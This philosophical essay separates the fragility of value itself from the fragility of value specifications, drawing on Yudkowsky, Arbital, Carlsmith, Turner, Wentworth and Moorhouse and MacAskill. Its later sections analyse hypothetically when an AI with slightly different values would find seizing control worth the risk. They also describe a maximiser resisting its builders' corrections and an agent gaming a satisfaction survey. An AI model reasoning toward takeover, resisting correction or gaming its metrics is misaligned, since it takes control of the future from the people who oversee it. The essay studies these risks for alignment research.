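# Axiological fragility and the fragility of value specifications

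## What "value is fragile" was meant to say

The fragility of value is a thesis about how good the future could be and how easily most of that goodness could disappear. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named it in *Value is Fragile*, a blog essay of January 2009. People have argued about it ever since, often at cross purposes, because the phrase can refer to two different claims. The first is that the goodness of an outcome collapses if the outcome changes slightly. The second is that any description of goodness people give a powerful agent, whether a list, a rule or a trained model, will leave out something that matters, and the agent will act on what remains. A person can accept either claim and reject the other. *Value is Fragile* contains both, along with a third claim about where the standard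 for judging futures lies.

### The 2009 essay

Yudkowsky wrote the essay near the end of a long run of posts on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog he then shared with the economist Robin Hanson. His thesis is that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". A goal system is whatever part of an agent ranks outcomes and steers towards those it ranks highest. He does not define metamorals in the essay, but presumably means the standards people use to correct their morals, such as the sense that a custom can be unfair even when everyone follows it.

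He is answering a cosmopolitan, someone who thinks it provincial to insist on human values and would happily leave the galaxy to minds with other goals. He agrees that a civilisation of beings who look nothing like humans and trade goods no human could imagine would be a success. But he argues that no such civilisation will arise by itself, and that a future that doesn't inherit human values will probably be dull rather than strange. His stock example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary agent that always takes whichever action yields the most paperclips and would turn the whole universe into them if it could.

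The argument rests on three cases. In the first, a mind has nearly every human value except boredom, and it spends the rest of time replaying one highly optimised experience. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom*, posted earlier the same month, describes boredom as a wish for a steady trickle of novelty at a middle level. People don't mind that breathing is repetitive or that the laws of physics stay the same, but they would get bored of playing one level of a video game for ever, even if its colours changed each time, because they would still learn nothing.

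The second mind knows which feelings people enjoy but not that those feelings are supposed to be about anything. It feels as though it has made a discovery or helped a friend, but it has done neither. Yudkowsky likens it to an experience machine, the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary device that supplies any experience its user wants. In the third case, an agent makes real discoveries, but nobody is conscious to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits that he does not know whether this case is possible.

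### Three claims in one essay

The first claim, about worth, is that human value has more than one dimension whose loss alone would mean "the Future becomes null". "A single blow and all value shatters," Yudkowsky writes, but he immediately adds that only some single blows would do this.

A second claim is about what a mind contains. Yudkowsky's cases start with a mind that holds "almost the whole specification" of what people value, minus one entry, rather than with a world that lacks novelty or consciousness. They then describe the world such a mind would build. He raised the same worry in an earlier post, *Fake Utility Functions*, which imagines a superintelligence that wants everything for people that they want for themselves, except control over their own lives. He expects a fate worse than death there, rather than just an empty future. *In Praise of Boredom* puts the loss from removing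 sympathy, boredom or consciousness at "most of the expected value". The size of the loss therefore varies from post to post, and "null" is one estimate among several.

The third claim is about the standard of judgement. Changing human morals for the better, rather than merely changing them, requires a criterion of improvement, and Yudkowsky holds that this criterion would be "physically represented in our brains, and our brains alone". He therefore expects no rescue from outside. A paperclip maximizer would not notice that its goal was a mistake, because nothing in it represents the standard by which that goal is bad. Read literally, the quoted claim is about where the criterion is represented, but readers can easily take it to mean that human attitudes are what make things good. The charge that fragility presupposes subjectivism starts from this stronger reading.

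Together these claims are meant to support the thesis sentence, which amounts to the claim that a future will be good only if values inherited from humans shape it. Taken strictly, this is a stronger claim than Yudkowsky wants to make. He says in *In Praise of Boredom* that if an alien species had independently evolved sympathy, boredom and consciousness, "we might even want to be friends". Those aliens would have inherited nothing from humans, and their brains would contain the relevant standards too. The inheritance claim makes more sense as a claim about what humans leave behind than about every civilisation in the universe.

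The cosmopolitan strand continues in an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say they mean "valuable" by a standard broad enough to include very odd alien societies, not just valuable to people of the twenty-first century. They worry that most possible minds would not share that breadth, and that the first one to gain control of a region of space could stop any others from existing there. Soares adds a parable in which a machine fills galaxy after galaxy with intricate puppet shows, no two alike, with no conscious being anywhere to watch. The parable repeats the third case from 2009 and adds that complexity does not make up for the lack of a conscious audience.

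Each of the 2009 cases needs a causal premise, that a mind with the gap would bring about the empty world, and an evaluative premise, that this world would be worth next to nothing. Nearly all the argument in the essay supports the causal premise. In the boredom case, Yudkowsky argues that the great majority of agents that maximise something would explore only for as long as exploring was useful, and would then repeat the best known option indefinitely. He is responding to the hope that every intelligent agent would eventually get bored, since any agent looking for the best option has to divide its effort between trying new things and using the best thing it has found so far. Humans want novelty for its own sake because evolution turned a useful habit into an end in itself, and other minds need not share that history.

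Yudkowsky relies on the reader's agreement for the evaluative premise, and not every reader agrees. In the essay *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reports that various friends of his hold ethical views on which it would be fine to repeat the best experience forever or to live inside an experience machine. Carlsmith says that if they would still hold those views on reflection, they are in effect paperclip maximizers relative to Yudkowsky. That seems an awkward result for a thesis about *human* value, but it bears only on the first claim, because Carlsmith's friends could accept everything Yudkowsky says about what a mind without boredom would do.

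### The 1,000-byte version

Yudkowsky later helped build Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. Arbital's *Complexity of value* divides the idea into three propositions. The first is that what we want from an AI consists of a great many independent facts, which no single simple rule generates. The second is that attempts to compress those facts into one elegant principle fail, as Jeremy Bentham's attempt to reduce all good to pleasure did.

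The third is fragility. Suppose someone had an exact specification of worthwhile happiness that was 1,000 bytes long, about the length of a long paragraph. An AI working from only 950 of those bytes may produce 0% of the value, rather than the 95% one might expect. A familiar example is an AI that has grasped everything about a life well lived except that somebody has to be conscious to live it.

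Arbital uses an imaginary conversation to suggest why the text would be so long. A programmer asks an AI for worthwhile happiness, and the AI proposes a universe tiled with tiny learning programs, each receiving a high reward. The programmer objects and supplies more examples. The AI then suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre and, after more correction, a human in a simulated world. When the programmer says that relationships ought to be real, the AI asks what makes a relationship good. At every step it needs a fact it could not have worked out from the earlier answers.

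Length and fragility are still separate. A large photograph takes megabytes to store but survives the loss of many pixels, while a safe's four-digit code is short but useless with one digit wrong. So the first two propositions could be true and the third false. The step from 1,000 bytes to 950 illustrates what might happen if value behaved more like the code than the photograph; it isn't a measurement, since nobody has an exact specification to cut.

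In this example, the AI acts differently because its definition is damaged, but what is worth having stays the same. The damaged version scores zero when judged by the intact 1,000 bytes. The example doesn't establish how fast worth declines between the best world and a slightly different *world*, because the two AIs may build worlds that are not remotely alike.

### The terms of the dispute

The value function, V, gives each outcome a number for how good it truly is, whatever makes that true. If a world of friendship and discovery is better than a world of paperclips, V gives it the higher number. A specification, S, is any description of V that guides an agent, whether a written rule, a list, a formula or a learned model. "Keep waiting times short" is a specification of good hospital care, and a poor one if staff can satisfy it by turning patients away. In Arbital's example, the 1,000 bytes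 are a specification that matches V on happiness, and the 950 bytes are one that does not.

An axiology is a theory of what V looks like. In the narrow sense, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory*, axiology is the study of which things are good and how good they are. Hedonism, for example, is an axiology on which only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. Yudkowsky is making an axiological claim when he says that a universe without novelty is worth nothing, and so are Carlsmith's friends when they disagree.

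A further question, in metaethics, is what, if anything, makes an axiology true. This matters here because, as Arbital concedes, nobody can conclusively establish that value is complex without first settling on a metaethics that makes clear there is no prior reason for goodness to be simple. The main positions are easiest to tell apart by their accounts of a single sentence, such as "It would be bad to replay one perfect afternoon for ever."

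For a moral realist, the sentence states a fact and could be true even if everyone loved the idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Moral Realism* requires realists to hold only that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true, but it notes that some accounts add independence from human thought. Disputes about fragility depend on that added condition. The same encyclopedia's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates it with a diamond, which is carbon whatever anyone thinks but would be worth less than $1,000 if everybody thought it worth less. Realists think badness, like the diamond's being carbon, does not depend on opinion.

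Subjectivists think it is more like the price. On the simple version, the endless afternoon is bad because the speaker, or the speaker's society, disapproves of it. (Some philosophers use "subjectivism" only for the narrower view that a moral judgement reports the speaker's own attitude, but here it covers the broader family.) On the idealised version, its badness depends on what people would think after learning the relevant facts and reflecting on them. Someone charmed by the endless afternoon might recoil after realising that nothing else would ever happen, and the verdict would then rest on the recoil rather than the charm. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition* also appeals to idealisation. It sets out a theory on which asking what is right means asking where our present way of deciding would lead if we extended it in directions such as knowing more. Whether this makes Yudkowsky a subjectivist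 is a separate question.

Expressivists deny that the sentence reports anything, even an attitude. A person can say that she dislikes a play, or she can boo it. The encyclopedia's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* uses this contrast to distinguish simple subjectivists, who think moral speech works like the report, from expressivists, some of whom think it works much more like the booing. Error theorists agree with realists that the sentence is an attempt to state a moral fact, but they think there are no such facts, much as an atheist understands "God loves you" and thinks it untrue.

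### Two fragilities under one name

Axiological fragility is the claim that V itself falls steeply when an outcome changes slightly, by some stated measure of "slightly". Whether it is true doesn't depend on anyone writing down a goal or building a machine. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider this kind of fragility in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) when they ask whether a single flaw could undo most of the worth of a rich, free and happy civilisation. Specification fragility is the claim that S leaves out or distorts parts of V that matter, so that acting on S loses much of the value available. These labels are for sorting the arguments, and Yudkowsky uses neither.

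His cases make the two hard to tell apart because the same word describes both the cause and the effect. Removing boredom from the mind removes novelty from the world, so "just one thing is missing" seems to describe the specification and the outcome equally well. It is accurate for the specification, but it is accurate for the outcome only if one counts by listing valued features, since a universe that replays a single experience differs from a thriving civilisation in almost every physical detail.

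The essay's wording adds to the confusion by using "shatter" for two different things. In one passage Yudkowsky writes that "all value shatters", meaning the worth of the future. Later he writes that the "physical representation" of human values, something inside a brain or a machine, will shatter. He does distinguish that representation from what it represents, "a worthwhile universe", but only in passing, near the end.

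Later accounts have repeated the mixture. A summary from the LessWrong wiki, reproduced in a rerun of the essay on that forum, begins with the strange and interesting universe that people would get if things went right. It then describes someone who builds an AI and gets everything right except for omitting one thing that humans value, which leaves the future dull or empty. The summary moves straight from there to the thesis about inheritance, as if the one restated the other. Carlsmith sets the three cases beside the 1,000-byte passage and draws a single broad lesson from Yudkowsky's work, that extreme optimisation for a "slightly-wrong utility function" tends to lead to valueless or horrible outcomes. Following the researcher Katja Grace, he adds that dropping boredom or consciousness altogether is a rather specific way of being slightly wrong. His lesson is about specifications, but the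 line he quotes to support it, the one about the single blow, is about worth.

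## How the two claims come apart

Let V assign a number to every world an agent could bring about, and let b be the best of those worlds. Given a measure of the distance between worlds, such as the share of resources put to a different use, V is axiologically fragile by that measure if it drops most of the way to zero a short distance from b. The result can differ between the worst nearby world and a typical one, because V may drop sharply in a few directions from b and only slightly in most.

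Specification fragility concerns a single world, m, which an agent picks when it maximises S. The loss is V(b) − V(m). The definition doesn't require m to be near b, and in Yudkowsky's cases m is very far from b.

### Ten goods and one budget

Suppose an agent divides 10 units of resources among ten goods, such as friendship, knowledge and novelty, and V is the product of the ten amounts. The best division gives one unit to each good, which makes V equal to 1. Now suppose the agent maximizes an S that multiplies only nine of the amounts, because whoever wrote it forgot novelty. The agent puts about 1.11 units into each of the nine and nothing into novelty. This world scores about 2.58 on S, compared with 1 for the best world, but it scores 0 on V.

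If V is instead the sum of the square roots of the amounts, each extra unit of a good adds less than the unit before. The best division is again one unit each, and V is 10. An S that leaves out novelty leads the agent to exactly the same world as before, but V now rates that world at 9.49, a loss of about 5%. Forgetting five of the goods would cost 29%, and an S that mentioned only one good would still secure nearly a third of the value. (These percentages count a world with none of the goods as zero. If people already lived in a world worth 9, forgetting novelty would cost them about half of the improvement open to them.)

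The product is almost flat around the best world, though it might seem a perfect model of fragile value. Cutting one good by 10% and spreading the difference over the other nine lowers V by only about 0.6%. Halving the good lowers V by 19%, and cutting it by 90% lowers V by 76%. V falls to zero only when the good is removed altogether. So V can change little when the amounts of goods change moderately and still fall to zero when one is missing, and "slightly different" has no single meaning even for one simple formula.

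An S can also include every good but weight them wrongly. If S takes the square root of novelty before multiplying, so that novelty counts for half as much as it should, the agent gives it 0.53 units and V comes to 0.84. This error reduces V by 16%, while leaving novelty out reduces it by 100%. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that Neth criticised an earlier formal model for covering only descriptions that leave something out. Grace expects machine learning to make the milder kind of error, because a trained model's representation of a face seldom leaves out the nostrils.

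The substantive question is whether plenty of the other goods can make up for the lack of one, regardless of how V is written. The first V is a product, but taking its logarithm turns it into a sum and ranks worlds in the same order. An amount of zero then contributes minus infinity, which no finite amount of the other goods can offset.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz regards additivity as a constraint on how we describe our ultimate values, rather than a discovery about them. If happiness seems to make a world better when a virtuous person has it and worse when a vicious person does, he would say that we ultimately value people getting what they deserve. One could treat consciousness similarly. Instead of multiplying the value of friendship by consciousness, one would list conscious friendship, conscious discovery and so on as separate goods and add their values. A world without consciousness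 would then lack every good on the list, so all value could be lost even under an additive description.

### Four combinations

Steepness and misdescription can vary independently. For example, V could be 1 when each of the ten goods gets between 0.99 and 1.01 units, and 0 otherwise. This V is about as fragile as a value function can be, because moving 0.02 units from one good to another can reduce it from 1 to 0. But a single sentence describes it completely, and an agent that maximises an S consisting of that sentence loses nothing if it can carry out its plans precisely enough.

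Now suppose that only total pleasure matters. This V is simple and not fragile, since a world with 1% less pleasure is only 1% worse. Someone running a hospital or a country might still describe it with the average score on a satisfaction questionnaire. An agent that maximised the score could bribe or frighten the respondents, or fill in the forms itself, and a world with perfect scores might contain no pleasure at all. A hedonist who thinks Yudkowsky is wrong about boredom and experience machines therefore has as much reason as anyone to worry about S.

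| | Maximising S keeps most of the value | Maximising S loses most of the value |
|---|---|---|
| V changes little when amounts shift slightly | Sum of square roots, one good omitted: 5% lost | Product, one good omitted: all lost. Total pleasure, described by a satisfaction score: possibly all lost |
| V collapses when amounts shift slightly | Narrow band, described exactly: nothing lost | Narrow band, but S asks for 0.9 units of one good: all lost |

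The table measures closeness by amounts. If closeness were measured instead by counting which goods are present, the product would move to the bottom row, because a world with nine of the ten goods would count as close to the best one. Moorhouse and MacAskill's five-factor model of the future's value also multiplies its factors, so the conclusions drawn from it also depend on how closeness is measured.

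### How small is a small error?

Comparing descriptions requires a measure of closeness, just as comparing worlds does. One demanding standard is that S must never differ from V by more than e in any world. An agent that maximises such an S loses at most 2e. It picks m, so S(m) is at least S(b), and therefore V(m) ≥ S(m) − e ≥ S(b) − e ≥ V(b) − 2e. The S that omits novelty falls far short of this standard in the product case. It agrees with V at the best world, where both are 1, but differs from V by 2.58 at the world it leads to.

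One could instead ask how often S is wrong. Cross and colleagues do this for a finite set of possible states, with human values and the agent's values both on a scale from 0 to 1. They call the agent's values catastrophic if optimising them ever more powerfully drives human value to its minimum, whatever the starting point or method of optimisation. In their example, an AI controls two switches at a railway junction. People give 0.9 to the state in which both trains go straight on, 0.7 and 0.4 to the two states in which only one train turns, and 0 to the state in which both turn and crash. An AI that agrees about the first three states but rates the crash at 1 is right about three of the four states, or 75%, and will choose the crash.

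With twenty switches there would be over a million configurations, and an AI that was wrong about just one of them could still choose the worst. Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no state as perfect, a test that tolerates even one misrated state will let some catastrophic set of values through. This is less of a risk if people do regard some states as perfect. Nothing on a capped scale can outrank those states, so a catastrophic agent would have to underrate every one of them as well as overrate the worst state. These theorems establish that such catastrophic values exist, but not how likely a training process is to produce them.

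In a review of an essay in which Grace doubted that small errors would lose everything, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that much of the debate about fragility has gone wrong by leaving questions like these unstated. He treats value fragility as a measure of sensitivity, meaning how much a small change at the start worsens the result by human standards, given the rules by which the situation develops. Changing the goal of an agent that maximises it is a different experiment from changing the data from which an agent learns its goal. People can also agree completely about what is valuable and how far the AIs' goals are from it, yet disagree about fragility because they expect different dynamics. Someone who expects a single AI to take over quickly and maximise a fixed goal will call value fragile, while someone who expects many AIs, working under institutions that correct their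 mistakes, will call it robust.

Turner therefore wants to divide the dispute into three questions. The first is which errors a given method of optimisation tolerates, and the second is which arrangements of agents and institutions withstand a given set of errors. The third, which is empirical, is what people will actually build. He uses recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see on social media, to show how much the dynamics matter. He thinks the same flaws in their training would have done less damage in a society that already managed the effects of machine learning well.

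John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, had commented on Grace's essay that "distance" is not a predefined concept. Two worlds that seem similar to a person may be far apart in the way a neural network represents them, and vice versa. He replied to Turner that it is better to leave out the dynamics and ask which distance metrics make value fragile. His reason was that if fragility can be studied apart from any particular scenario, people can work out the answer once and then ask only which metric suits the scenario they care about. For a sudden takeover by one AI, the metric would probably depend on which things that AI treats as similar. For an economy of competing AI-run companies, two outcomes might count as close if they were about equally profitable.

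Turner asked whether this brings the dynamics back in, since something has to produce the errors. Wentworth answered that once we know which errors occur, we can ask how bad they are without knowing how they arose. He then offered a formulation that Turner accepted as what he'd had in mind. An agent's choices lead to a world, which is scored by V, and we ask when the worlds that maximise a faulty S are also nearly the best by V, given limits on which worlds the agent can reach. The dynamics still enter this formulation through those limits.

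To show what an answer might look like, Wentworth proposed a toy model. Near the best world, one can approximate V by

V(b + h) ≈ V(b) + ½ hᵀHh,

where h is a small change to the world and H, the Hessian, is the grid of V's second derivatives. There is no term in h alone because V is level at its peak. The Hessian's eigenvectors are independent directions in which the world could change, and its eigenvalues show how sharply V curves along each. If the agent can move only in directions with eigenvalues near zero, every nearby world it can reach is almost as good as the best. If it can also move in the sharply curved directions, an error in S that pushes it that way will be expensive.

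For the ten goods, with the budget fully spent, this approximation puts the product at 1 minus half the sum of the squared changes. It predicts that cutting one good by 10% reduces the value by 0.56%, which is close to the true 0.59%. But it also predicts that removing the good leaves 44% of the value, when in fact none remains. It does even worse with the narrow band, where V has no curvature at the best world, so the approximation misses the sharp drop just beyond. Wentworth himself said that the model has a very long list of problems. This one seems to me the most relevant to the dispute, because curvature at b describes axiological fragility, while an agent maximising a faulty S may end up far from b.

 

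A suitable metric now exists for one well-defined setting, in which a reward function scores each step an agent takes and a policy is a rule for choosing steps. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) explains why two reward functions can't be compared by subtracting one set of scores from the other and measuring the size of the difference. Multiplying every score by a million gives a reward function that is numerically far from the original but has the same best policy. A reward function with tiny scores is also numerically close to its own negative, which ranks all policies in the opposite order.

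Their alternative removes differences that cannot affect the ranking of policies, rescales both functions to the same size, and then measures the distance between them. They prove that this distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst loss that can come from optimising one function in place of the other. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for that loss to be low, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains.

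The new metric supports both sides of the exchange. It gives Wentworth a way to determine how harmful an error is, but computing it requires the environment's transition function, the rule for what follows each action, so it also depends on Turner's dynamics. An earlier measure called EPIC doesn't use the transition function, and Skalse and colleagues show that it gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the worst loss. The new metric also needs both reward functions as inputs, so V must already be written down, in which case S is unnecessary.

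Turner also distinguishes fragility in concept space from fragility that comes from a hard maximiser, an agent that pursues its S as far as it can. Human value might be very sensitive to small changes in our concepts and still be safe in practice if agents optimised mildly. One proposal for mild optimisation is the quantilizer, which picks at random from a top fraction of its options instead of taking the very best. On the railway with twenty switches and one misrated configuration, an agent that picked from its top 1% would choose the disastrous configuration about once in 10,000 attempts, whereas a hard maximiser would choose it every time. The quantilizer would usually miss the best configuration too. Conversely, a hard maximiser with a nearly correct S might do harm even if V is not fragile, for instance because its builders made some other mistake and it resists their attempts to fix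 it.

### Fragility between two sets of values

So far V has been the true ranking of worlds, but one version of the thesis doesn't need a true ranking. In 2024 Carlsmith defined value fragility as a relation between two agents whose values, after reflection, differ slightly. The claim is that a future optimised very intensely for one agent's values will be quite low in value by the other's. The second agent's values replace V, and the first agent's replace S. Neither agent's values have to be correct, so a realist and a subjectivist can discuss the claim on equal terms. For the same reason, the claim implies only that a future would be bad by somebody's standard, not that it would be bad.

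Carlsmith separates the claim that slightly wrong values would be disastrous under intense optimisation from the claim that people who start out slightly different will still disagree after thinking everything through. Either could be true without the other. For example, a wide range of people might converge on one set of values, even if any small departure from that set would be disastrous under intense optimisation. His best guess is that slightly different versions of one person would often converge. He also says he would be unsurprised if the ideal futures of many other people were pretty great by his own standards.

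Carlsmith also gives counterexamples to the fragility claim. An agent that wants at least one paperclip would be happy in the universe of an agent that wants as many as possible, though the second agent would be miserable in a universe with just one. People who care mainly about preventing suffering have little to fear from a universe of paperclips, staples or rocks. And if one agent gives even modest weight to the other's values, its ideal future may contain a good deal of what the other wants. Carlsmith also suspects that the paperclip example makes fragility look more plausible than it is, because wanting only paperclips is much more than slightly different from having human values. He finds it far less clear how hard an AI with a slightly odd idea of honesty or helpfulness would have to optimise before its choices differed from those of a truly honest and helpful one.

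He is mainly interested in what fragility implies about AI takeover. Fragility bears most directly on what an AI would do with the world once it had control, and much less on whether it would seize control when doing so is easy. An AI might, for example, get 99% of what it could get by ruling alone if humans ran the future. If takeover were certain to succeed and the AI had no objection to the means, the last 1% could still be reason enough to take over.

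When takeover is risky, fragility matters again, this time from the AI's point of view. Suppose the AI rates a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. If it rates a human-run future at 99, it should attempt a takeover only when it is more than 99% sure of succeeding. If its values differ slightly from ours and fragility holds between them, it might rate the human-run future at 1, and then it should attempt a takeover even with a 2% chance of success. This is why Carlsmith is interested in credible commitments to share power with AIs, which could make a human-run future acceptable to an AI even when its values still differ from ours.

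Many people feel that fragility is less of a worry if power is spread among many agents. Carlsmith shares some of that intuition but hasn't found a strong argument for it. If a hundred AIs divided the universe and each filled its share with a different office supply, humans would be no better off than if a single AI filled it all with paperclips. He questions whether such a division is likely, since agents who have to live alongside one another may shape the future in a healthier way. He doesn't claim to know how that would work.

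### Complex values and simple futures

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI and philosophy since the 1990s, pointed out that people are also too quick to assume that an agent with complex values will create a complex future. He asks us to imagine an alien with all the values of a typical human plus one more, a wish to fill the universe with "orgasmium", matter arranged to experience as much pleasure as possible. The alien cares about this far more than about everything else combined. While it lacks the means to do this, it lives much like a human. But if it passed its values on to a superintelligent AI, the AI would make the universe very simple, even though the alien's values are slightly more complex than ours.

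Dai thinks humans may resemble this alien more than they suppose. The resources of a galaxy would easily satisfy most of our wants, and only a few could always be satisfied further with more. Those few would then shape most of the future. If so, an S containing only those few might secure nearly all the value, even though it left out most of what people care about.

Suppose nine of the ten goods are worth 100 each for the first unit and nothing after that, the tenth is worth 1 per unit without limit, and V adds everything up. With a budget of 10 units, an agent that optimizes an S mentioning only the tenth good gets 10 out of a possible 901. With a budget of a million, it gets 1,000,000 out of a possible 1,000,891. The larger budget cuts the loss from about 99% to less than 0.1%, even though S is just as crude as before.

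Dai said that this works only if the values add together. If the nine modest goods multiply the value of the tenth, leaving them out eliminates all the value, however many resources are available. He presented the idea as something to investigate, and warned that people could misuse it to excuse a favourite single principle. It does show that a long list of human values is not enough to establish specification fragility. That also requires knowing how the values combine, and how much each would still matter to people who had the resources for almost anything.

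## The case that value itself is fragile

The shape of V also depends on how goods combine and on how much more of them is worth having once resources are almost unlimited. *No Easy Eutopia*, by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, takes up both questions and makes the fullest case so far for axiological fragility. The research group Forethought published it in August 2025 as part of the series *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025). Yudkowsky relied on his readers to agree that a world without novelty or consciousness would be worthless. Moorhouse and MacAskill try to show that a future with no such obvious gap could delight everyone living in it and still be worth a small fraction of what was possible.

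*No Easy Eutopia* compares reaching an excellent future to sailing to an uninhabited island. An expedition may succeed because the island is large or because the crew navigates well. The essay is about the size of the island, and the next one is about the navigation, or whether people would come to agree on what is good and aim for it.

### Measuring a future with a gamble

To say that one future is worth half as much as another, one needs a scale, and Moorhouse and MacAskill build theirs from gambles. Extinction scores 0 and a best feasible future scores 1. The score of any other future F is the probability p at which a guarantee of F would be exactly as good as a gamble that yields the best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise:

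V(F) = p.

A future F scores 0.3 if a guarantee of F is as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. A future that scores above 0.5 is "mostly great", and one that scores above 0.9 is near-best, or a "eutopia". The "best feasible" future is the one at the 99.99th percentile, so things would go better in only one case in 10,000.

The method works for any ranking of prospects that meets four conditions. The ranking must cover every pair of prospects. If A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C. Anything ranked between two outcomes must be exactly as good as some gamble between them. Mixing the same third outcome into two prospects, with the same probability, must not change which is better.

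The scale measures how good a future is, not how much happiness it contains. A world with a millionth of the happiness of the best one could still score 0.8, if a guarantee of it were as good as an 80% chance of the best. A high score for a gamble also doesn't mean that anyone may take it, since a person can think the gamble is the better prospect and still think it very wrong to run such a risk on other people's behalf.

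Both ends of the scale are slightly imprecise. In the comments on MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a reader called OscarD pointed out that extinction could come violently and soon, or after a billion pleasant years. MacAskill agreed that he and Moorhouse should at least have said "near-term extinction". OscarD also asked whether anything important happens in the top 0.01% of futures, in which case the scale might extend far past 1.

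The benchmark raises another difficulty. The best feasible future is drawn from all possible futures, including those in which people work hard to bring about whatever is best. But Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how rare great futures are when people make no more of that effort than they do today. If there were even a one-in-a-thousand chance that people would make a determined effort and succeed, the resulting future would set the standard, and every future without that extra effort might look poor by comparison.

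### What could be wrong with a happy world

Moorhouse and MacAskill test the scale on a future they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it, and they are wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, science advances safely, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare getting this world for certain with a gamble that has a 10% chance of a best-case future and a 90% chance of extinction. Their intuitions strongly favour the certain option, but they conclude that those intuitions are mistaken.

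Their first argument is historical. Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishment, and often even the victims didn't see that these things were wrong. Today farms inflict miserable lives on tens of billions of animals a year, which may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. People who don't care about animals usually think some other catastrophe is happening. For a cosmopolitan it may be the millions of children who die of preventable diseases, for an opponent of abortion the 70 million abortions a year, and for many religious believers the fact that most people follow the wrong faith.

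Wealth and freedom wouldn't necessarily remove flaws like these. If total happiness matters most, a hundred billion people may be far too few. Humans might own the digital minds that work for them, which could be a grave wrong even if the minds enjoyed the work. If the minds could vote instead, they might soon outnumber humans and control everything, which would be a disaster on views that give human values special importance. A universe of blissful beings without friendship or knowledge would be close to ideal to a hedonist, but almost worthless to someone who thinks those goods matter in themselves. Settling the galaxies might be the greatest achievement in history, or it might destroy a wilderness that should have been left untouched forever. For many of these choices, no option would lead to a great outcome on every reasonable moral view.

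But most of these examples involve people acting on a mistaken theory of wellbeing, population or ownership. A society's moral beliefs are a kind of S, so the examples show that a wrong S can lead to a world that scores badly on V. They also show that the hedonist's V and the pluralist's V are far apart, but that doesn't make either of them steep. A universe of bliss machines differs greatly from a universe of friends and scholars, so comparing the two doesn't show that a small change can destroy most of the value.

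Pairs of worlds that differ in only one respect are better evidence. Imagine two societies with the same people and technology, and equally cheerful digital workers, except that in one the workers are legally somebody's property. Or imagine two that look identical from outside, but only one has conscious digital inhabitants. If V differs greatly between such worlds, it is steep by a natural measure of closeness. In the ownership case, that requires owning a willing worker to be bad enough to outweigh most of the good in that world, and Moorhouse and MacAskill say only that it might be wrong in itself. The consciousness case needs a much weaker premise, and I suspect more people would accept it.

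They also offer a psychological explanation of why common-sense utopia seems nearly ideal. People tend to think that life would be almost perfect if they had one more thing, but once they get it, they notice what else is missing. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), MacAskill observes that medieval peasants would probably have taken today's rich countries for Cockaigne, their mythical land of plenty, yet nobody who lives in one thinks it is perfect. This explains why standards keep rising, but it doesn't show which standard is right, since people who have grown used to plenty may underrate it.

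### Five factors multiplied together

To explain how one flaw could spoil an otherwise excellent future, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that value may be a product of fairly independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A world of happy and free clones would then fall far short of the ideal, and so would a world of many kinds of happy drone. In their toy model, each factor is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. With five factors,

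V = x₁ × x₂ × x₃ × x₄ × x₅.

Each of the five factors averages one half, so their product, V, averages (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores about 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. In another of their examples, six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78 but multiply to 0.021.

They define the best feasible future as the one at the 99.99th percentile, but here they use the 99.9th. At the 99.99th percentile V is about 0.64, so a mostly-great future must reach half that, 0.32, and about 0.6% of futures do. At the 99.9th percentile V is 0.48, so the threshold falls to 0.24 and about 1.6% of futures are mostly great. They suggest calling a moral view "fussy" if fewer than about 1% of likely futures are mostly great on it, so this model is fussy under their definition of the best feasible future but not at the percentile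 they use here.

The assumption of independence matters far more. Suppose a single random number x sets all five factors, so that their product V is x⁵. Each factor still averages one half, but V now averages 1/6 instead of 1/32, and about 13% of futures are mostly great. Moorhouse notes in the comments on the summary that making the factors more correlated can greatly raise the expected value of the future without improving any factor's average. Some correlation seems likely, since a society that reasons well about digital minds would probably reason well about population too. But some goods may also compete, as diversity and equality might, and that would make great futures rarer.

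Like the product of ten goods, this one falls fairly slowly near its peak. Lowering one factor from 1 to 0.9 reduces the value by a tenth, and a future with 0.87 on all five factors has about half the value of a perfect one. Great futures are rare in this model mainly because five independent random numbers are seldom all high.

Moorhouse and MacAskill support the model with a comparison to individual lives. Someone with good health, work and friendships but severe depression may be closer in wellbeing to the median person than to the people with the best lives. This is plausible, but depression is a small difference only when counted as one item on a list, since it can affect every hour of a person's day. In a footnote, they use a similar case to make the opposite point: a person whose only serious problem is chronic pain may have a poor life now but be close to an ideal one, if somebody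 finds a cure.

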